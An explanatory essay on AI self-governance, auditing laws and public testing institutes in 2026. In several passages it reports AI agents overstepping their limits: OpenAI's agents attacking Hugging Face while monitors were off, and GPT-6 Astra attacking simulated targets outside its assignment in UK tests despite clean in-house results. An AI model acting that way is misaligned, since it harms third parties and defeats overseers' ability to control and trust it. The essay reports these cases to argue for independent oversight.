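Anthropic's delay in November is unusual because, by the company's account, no incident prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay freed staff to work on security, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

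The pauses were mostly short. If time horizons double every four months, a developer that lost two full weeks would miss about 8% growth in time horizon, and one that lost six weeks would miss about 27%. These figures overstate the loss because other work continued during the pauses. The companies decided for themselves when it was safe to restart.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, before most of its competitors had a safety framework. The policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps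 and risk reports instead.

A company that promises to pause only when it is well ahead commits to very little if its main rival is close behind. Anthropic paused some training about six months after the newsletter Transformer covered the change in an article titled *The end of voluntary pauses*, so the title was premature. But Anthropic chose to pause, and its customers and critics had no way to hold it to the earlier promise.

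### Two companies and a pause

Anthropic's reason for the change is the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause for safety work or race ahead. The first number in each cell is company A's gain, and the second is company B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better by racing in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

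If a regulator fines any company that races an amount *p*, racing is worth 4 − *p* when the other company pauses and 1 − *p* when the other also races. Pausing is worth more in both cases once *p* exceeds 1. If the regulator catches only some offenders, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed 1, so a one in four chance requires a fine above 4. Better inspection can therefore reduce the fine needed to deter racing.

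The example assumes the companies choose only once, but they face the same choice again with every new model. Suppose each pauses until the other races and then races for ever, and each values the next round at a fraction *δ* of the current one. Pausing throughout is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Racing now brings 4, then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Pausing is at least as good if *δ* is 1/3 or more. Two companies that expect to compete for decades could easily meet that condition, provided each can see what the other is doing. The condition fails if one of them thinks the next model might settle the competition for good, as a developer might if it expects that model to build its own successors.

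Reputation also changes the payoffs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that responsible companies can start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If staff and customers reward a company for pausing, and that reward is worth more than 1, the company no longer gains by racing. The prospect of a lawsuit can have a similar effect, although the cost is uncertain and comes late.

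A rival abroad makes a pause harder. Suppose a foreign developer keeps racing regardless of what the two companies do, and this reduces the value of their joint pause from 3 to 0.5 each. They would now prefer to race together, which is worth 1 to each, and a domestic penalty would hold them to a pause they like less. The public might still be better off if they paused, because the table includes only the companies' gains, not the risk to everyone else.

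### What companies have promised together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's standing body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safeguards and helped create a research fund of more than $10 million. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This work is useful to companies that already want to be careful, but the Forum cannot make a member pause, so the incentive to race remains.

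*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme aimed at that incentive. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and other developers do the same. They resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The scheme comes in four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves when they will pause.
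- One auditor tests the models of several developers, which all pause if any model fails.
- The law requires both the tests and the pause.

The first version depends on reputation, and only the last gives a government the power to punish a company that races. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may also violate competition law.

Scribner reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated way of slowing risky jumps in capability. Amodei's September essay went further, arguing that developers must slow, though not halt, the improvement of their models. He links the essay's central phrase, "pacing the frontier", to an open letter of that name. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have done little good because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes people can learn a lot from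 today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

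Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei concedes that some forms of the second would be legally difficult without government support. On the third, he wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to admit embedded evaluators. This is some evidence for the race to the top. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed Amodei's call but expected research to continue at the same speed while companies held back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not have prevented the July attack, which began inside a company.

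On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

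The accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an undemanding one. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in outside evaluators, but both had promised to do that before they signed.

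### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

Trump's accord has a precedent in the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple a year later (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2024). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

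OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Companies lost points for secrecy as well as neglect, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. The zeros therefore mean that the public couldn't tell whether these 11 companies had kept their word, but they don't prove that the companies left their weights unguarded.

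For its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies on their safety practices. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could reduce this reliance on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and that METR can publicly dispute these without revealing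 the redacted content.

Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. An intermediate tier would give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic said outside evaluators need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. METR comes fairly close to meeting this standard, since it accepts no payment, although companies give it free use of their models. SecureBio's terms don't meet the condition on freedom to publish. In the weeks before the announcement, Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

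Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the state and banks can't choose or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but complains that neither has delivered the full access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect.

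Outsiders can help measure how fast a company is advancing. In a separate project, METR studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR attributes much of the speedup to help from AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was calling for a slowdown, but most of the year that METR studied came before his essay, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic broke its word.

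Anthropic redacted the more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help competitors accelerate too. He has a point, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could make the same argument. An official with a duty of secrecy could have read the full version.

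### Fourteen days

At the end of November, Amodei gave a first figure for pacing. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. He recommended that legislation binding every developer require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

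The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the offer so inadequate that it leaves him almost speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, and only if the older models contributed nothing to the research during the waits. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add roughly a year to a year and a half.

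Amodei describes the 14 days as a small experimental first step, and Anthropic may lengthen the period. He is willing to wait four to six times longer if his competitors have to wait as well, which gives a rough measure of the dilemma in the table above.

### How far to rely on the companies

Self-governance has advantages over law. Developers know their systems and can act as soon as a test result comes in. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra one evening and published it the next day, while the AI Act took more than three years to adopt. "Unfortunately, passing laws can take time," Amodei writes, so he wants companies to set standards while legislators work. Company rules can also apply across borders, because a safeguard built into Astra protects people in every country where OpenAI offers it.

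Governments can act quickly when they already have the powers they need. Scribner reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and that one returned in a limited form after the company added safeguards. Also, a company's rules don't bind Chinese rivals, or American ones that choose not to adopt them.

The most serious objection is the conflict of interest. Anthropic's shares began trading in November and soon fell below their initial price, so the people deciding whether to delay its next model further now have to consider disappointed shareholders. In Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm on AI* (2026), Gina Neff, a professor at the University of Cambridge, objects that OpenAI is responding to concerns about its models by having more AI agents research the problem internally, when people need better regulation and assurance.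 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted in the same article, is more sympathetic to OpenAI's warnings, but says the company should release far more of the evidence behind them if it wants others to act with it.

Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. As thezvi quotes him, "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In June he called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block a dangerous model, based on American aviation safety, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In his November essay, he adds embedded evaluators and speed limits to what the law should require.

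It seems right for legislatures to build on what companies have worked out for themselves. They could copy Astra's classification, the pauses and METR's access and make them permanent, and legislators now know that a developer can adopt these practices and stay in business. But writing them into law would not make them work. Anthropic already keeps one framework for SB 53 and another as its own policy, and thezvi worries that any developer could comply with a risk report requirement only on paper. He supports independent audits of these reports, but asks who would carry them out and who would decide whether a report was good enough.

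## Licensed private auditors as a link between law and research

One answer to thezvi's question is to have private specialists do the auditing while the government decides who is qualified. Legislators would not have to write technical tests into law, and companies would no longer be the only judges of their own safeguards. California passed two laws along these lines in September 2026, and the leading frontier AI bill in Congress depends on the same idea.

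### How the model works

The work is divided as follows:

1. The legislature sets the outcome it wants, such as an acceptable level of catastrophic risk.
2. A government agency licenses private auditors, usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs), after examining their staff, finances and methods.
3. Each developer hires an IVO and opens its models, records and offices to it.
4. The IVO judges whether the developer's safeguards achieve the outcome, using the best tests available at the time.
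5. The agency checks the IVOs' work and withdraws the licence of any that becomes lax or out of date.

Testing methods change fastest, and updating them doesn't require a legislative vote. If researchers invent a better way to detect sabotage by an AI agent, an independent verification organization (IVO) can adopt it the following week. But when an IVO has to decide what score counts as "acceptable", it is making part of the political decision.

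Gillian Hadfield proposed competing private regulators in her 2016 book *Rules for a Flat World*. She and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would require companies to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete on price and ingenuity, but all would have to meet the same government targets. For self-driving cars, the target could be a maximum accident rate. Officials can check that rate because cars have many small accidents, but frontier AI has no comparable statistic.

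Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer could opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) when users misused its models.

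Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to write software that shuts down a hospital. Without the certificate, the hospital could sue the developer, and a court would decide, perhaps years later, whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Under Ball's plan, the certificate would block that lawsuit. The hospital could still sue the criminal, but the criminal might be abroad or unable to pay.

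Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply to a certified company, and so would liability for harm not caused by a user's misuse. No customer told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so a certificate would probably not have protected the company from a lawsuit over that attack.

Ball's reward is worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents would have cost. A developer that expects to lose $20 million a year to such claims will accept scrutiny that costs less than that, but one that expects to lose nothing has no reason to join. Courts may well find that developers could not have foreseen what a user did, so the reward could be too small to attract the companies that most need inspecting. Also, if an auditor certified a developer by mistake, the victims would bear the loss.

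Ball mentions another benefit that doesn't depend on the legal protection. A private governing body could pass safety information between competitors, who may break antitrust law if they exchange it directly.

### California's two laws

California's SB 813 began close to Ball's plan but moved some way from it before becoming law. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. An early version would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers a legal presumption in their favour if sued, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The January 2026 version would have set up a state commission. Legislators had dropped both proposals by the time Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

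The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must name the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. An IVO may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but its fee can't depend on the result.

No developer has to hire an IVO. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor assessed it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The assessment therefore counts only as evidence, which protects developers less than Ball's shield would.

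The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or conducts AI audits for compliance with state law must be registered. Auditors must have no financial or business ties that would impair their judgement, and the agency can remove those that break the rules. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the signed version mentions only a ban during the audit, so an auditor could apparently join the company as soon as the audit ends. The state expected a 2025 version of the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

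California has thus arranged for a supply of auditors without requiring anyone to use them. They may gain some customers from 2028 under Illinois' audit requirement. For now, SB 813 mostly requires officials to write criteria, though *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents it as California taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to do so.

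### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would make large companies hire auditors. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which they then split into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced the one on frontier safety, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

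| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; report on internal use every three months; hire an auditor every year |
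| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO |

The annual audit, like the one in Illinois, checks whether a company has followed its own framework. An IVO has to judge whether that framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Its assessment also covers models that the company uses only internally.

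An IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording first. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any weaknesses, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

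An IVO cannot itself stop a model, and a developer can release one without waiting for the IVO's approval. The bill sets no fine for simply rejecting a recommendation, though later regulations could require some corrections.

The bill's incident reporting would improve on California's. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so a developer would find it much harder to argue that an attack like July's fell outside the law. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which is clearer than SB 53's undefined "discovery".

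The weakest part is the outcome that the IVOs are supposed to verify. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $200 billion and it might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the probability of the disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected loss is $300 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently tell whether the probability is 1% or 3%, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts. Voters might also reject a 1% chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits, particularly if the developer received much of them.

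Supporters value the bill's flexibility. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal to date because it licenses IVOs instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the developer ignored a proper warning from the IVO.

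The thresholds are less flexible, because officials can raise the figures for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### Federal preemption and the bill's prospects

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state law. The June draft would have barred states from regulating how developers build models. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. Conservatives objected too, and Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

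The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no expiry date. States could not impose new requirements on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws, so the bill probably would not have blocked California's November suit against OpenAI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets of the preemption.

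The timing of this swap is careless. The bill doesn't delay preemption, but it would give developers a year to publish their federal frameworks and officials 180 days to set up incident reporting. If courts read the clause as the sponsors do, California's rules could lapse months before anything replaced them. Trahan has since moved towards a federal minimum. Broadband Breakfast reports that more protective state laws would stand, according to a summary from her office dated 19 November.

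OpenAI supports the compulsory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had never before backed a federal mandate of this kind. OpenAI already admits outside assessors, so the mandate would require little change from it and would also bind its competitors.

The bill began with three sponsors from each party and, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the floor in December. On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation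 before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act had not become law at the start of December. If it doesn't pass by 3 January, it expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House where Democrats hold at least 259 seats, by Lau and colleagues' count.

### Review by the government itself

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, would make government review mandatory. The main attraction is that a public examiner doesn't depend on the developer for business. An official can also see secrets that a company would hesitate to show a private firm whose next client might be a competitor. And the agency that finds a danger can have the power to act on it.

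The government would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay far more. Congress could fund more examiners, and according to Vedomosti the wider legislation proposes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. But public examiners answer to politicians, who may want to help a domestic company win a race or hurt one that criticizes them.

The two plans can work together. Private IVOs could carry out the routine assessments, while a smaller public team repeated some of them and decided whether to suspend models. The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way by letting officials order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, but it doesn't require them to check any.

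### Where private overseers got their power

American stockbrokers are overseen by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit funded mainly by the industry's fees and fines. FINRA has power over brokerages because those that deal with the public generally have to join, and expulsion would close the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Even so, both FINRA and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's firm without uncovering his enormous fraud.

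AI has no industry body that companies must join, so a company can leave the Frontier Model Forum and still sell its models. Congress could make membership compulsory, but government officials would have to supervise the body. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use government power unsupervised. The FRONTIER Act should avoid this problem by leaving the orders to the Secretary of Commerce, though that also makes its IVOs weaker than FINRA.

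The nuclear industry's arrangement depends more on shared interest. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect plants and grades them confidentially. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with the others, and bad grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that the utilities cooperated because another serious accident could have ruined them all.

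Rees also shows that INPO needed the backing of a public regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the company's leadership changed soon afterwards.

AI developers share some of this interest, since an attack by one company's agents leads to investigations of the whole industry. But the utilities of the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they could share best practices without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and either might gain from a scandal at the other.

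Insurers' power is financial. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected boilers before it insured them, and fire insurers paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. An insurer can lose money if its inspector misses a fault, so it wants an honest report. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion in damage and good safeguards cut the annual chance of a full claim from 1% to 0.5%. The expected annual payout falls from $10 million to $5 million, and the insurer can share the saving with a developer that passes the inspection.

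Some start-ups already combine audits with insurance for AI agents, which makes sense for frequent, modest losses such as a chatbot's false promises to customers. Catastrophes are harder to insure because the damage could exceed what any insurer could pay, and nobody knows whether a safeguard has halved the chance of an AI disaster, whereas boiler insurers could learn from many explosions. Developers have no general duty to insure against such harm. A legislature could impose one, as Congress did for nuclear plants, but the government would probably have to cover the largest losses.

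### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer chooses its own IVO. An IVO that writes a severe report may lose the contract, and a developer can look for the most lenient licensed IVO. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and many of the highest ratings proved worthless.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues for a competitive market of IVOs that are accountable for real-world outcomes. This accountability works when bad outcomes are common enough to expose a bad auditor. Suppose a strict IVO's clients have a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe and a lax one's have 1%. After ten years, the chance of having had no catastrophe is 99% for the strict IVO and 90% for the lax one. The lax IVO would have collected fees throughout, and the government probably couldn't tell from the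 record which IVO was lax.

The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. There is a fair reason for this, since one such lawsuit could bankrupt any firm small enough to specialise in AI safety. But the immunity means that the main check on an IVO is the threat of losing its licence, and an agency with only two or three IVOs will hesitate to close one.

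Legislators have a better remedy, which was tested in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Pollution is much easier to measure than catastrophic risk, but auditors have the same incentive to please a client. Legislators could copy the method in the FRONTIER Act by collecting fees from developers and letting the agency assign the IVOs.

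### A shortage of auditors

The number of people needed may be manageable. METR has six employees inside Anthropic. If six companies fell into the top tier and each needed a team of that size, the IVOs would need 36 people on site, plus support. The bill also lets IVOs subcontract specialised work, such as tests for biological weapons. But experienced people are scarce, and some of the best groups may not want the job. METR, for example, has a policy of taking no payment from the companies it evaluates, which a commercial contract would end.

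The state of the science also limits auditors' expertise. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessors to have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of skills. It also warns that evaluations are still unreliable, and licensing auditors does not improve the tests they use.

To deal with the scarcity of IVOs, the FRONTIER Act does not require a very large developer to retain one until a year after the government licenses the first with capacity to take on the work. This spares companies a duty they can't fulfil, but an administration that dislikes the law could delay the duty indefinitely by licensing nobody. It could justify the refusals because officials must find every element of an applicant's plan adequate to ensure acceptable risk before granting a licence, and nobody can honestly promise that today.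 A fixed date, with government examiners filling in until an IVO was ready, would remove this loophole.

### The cost to newcomers

Compulsory audits can protect established companies, because a fixed cost is a heavier burden on a small business. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this. A company at the bottom of the large tier spends an average of about $333 million a year on AI development, so a $5 million audit would add 1.5%. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models would not need an audit.

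Exempting newcomers too easily may be the greater danger. Like SB 53, the bill ties its heavier duties partly to revenue, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion but sold almost nothing would be exempt from even the annual audit. Spending alone would be a better criterion.

Established companies could still influence the standards. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful, but they may favour tests that suit their own companies' systems. The state should therefore publish the groups' proposals and say which ones it accepts.

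### Six months between reports

Dillingham criticises the June draft for having auditors report only twice a year. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.8-fold in the six months between reports, and a report may describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

The July bill addresses much of this criticism. It requires the IVO to report at least every six months and lets the IVO decide whether to report more often. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must say so within seven days.

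Those seven days start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, which may be long after the model changed. The bill gives the IVO access to systems and staff on request, so the IVO has to know when to ask. Evaluators who work inside the company, as METR's do at Anthropic, are more likely to notice that a new model has started running than those who visit twice a year.

Even a weekly report would be too slow to stop an attack like July's. Only the developer's own monitors can respond in time, so an IVO should test them without warning. A surprise inspection could have revealed that OpenAI's monitors were not running.

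## Public testing institutes and international bodies

Governments already employ people who could carry out surprise inspections. In Britain and the United States, however, these officials can normally examine a model only if its developer agrees, so some of the best public evidence about frontier models depends on developers' consent.

### From a test to a policy

An AI institute usually starts work on a model by signing an access agreement with the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with the US government in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as memoranda without legal force. The agreements let the institute that later became CAISI study new models before and after release.

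The institute then tests the model, sometimes with safeguards switched off. Testers normally give their findings to the developer privately, because anyone who read about an unfixed flaw could exploit it. Later the institute may publish a report without the dangerous details. It also briefs ministers, who can strengthen government networks, change what the state buys or propose a law.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. Sharing software is a less visible route from research to policy, since a test that many evaluators already run is a natural candidate for a technical standard.

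The developer has no duty to act on these findings. If AISI finds a serious flaw, it can tell the company, the minister and eventually the public, but the company can still release the model.

### Three institutions compared

The European AI Office has the legal powers that the British and American institutes lack.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A very small team without a permanent head | More than 125 people, many of them on other work, plus a panel of up to 60 outside experts |
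| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By law, for general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Power over developers | None | None of its own | Can demand documents, evaluate a model, and restrict or withdraw it |

The AI Office's scientific panel can send it a "qualified alert" when the experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the alert can lead the Office to use its powers. Scientists therefore have a formal role in enforcement, while a public authority makes the decision. But the Office is still buying in technical skill, and in 2025 it had to look for outside contractors to supply about €9 million of help with evaluating risks. AISI has tested frontier models for three years but, unlike the Office, has no power over their makers.

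CAISI is short of both. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at about an eighth of AISI's, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

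CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials closer to the president's advisers. The Associated Press said in November that its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. Some think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials might soften its findings to suit the industry. The critics' fear is hard to dismiss because, without published reports, outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what the White House announces.

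### What public tests have found

One AISI exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had averaged 16 steps.

An attacker must get through every step, so small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing the attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each one would finish the attack 30% of the time (0.963^32). At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Mythos Preview made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 7% and 65%. The exercise also had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-guarded company.

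In September AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment through software they relied on. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

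OpenAI's own traps had ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra never going after a forbidden target. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because AISI counted completed attacks and a more capable model completes more of what it attempts. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra reliably kept to its limits. This is a strong argument for a second tester that the developer does not employ.

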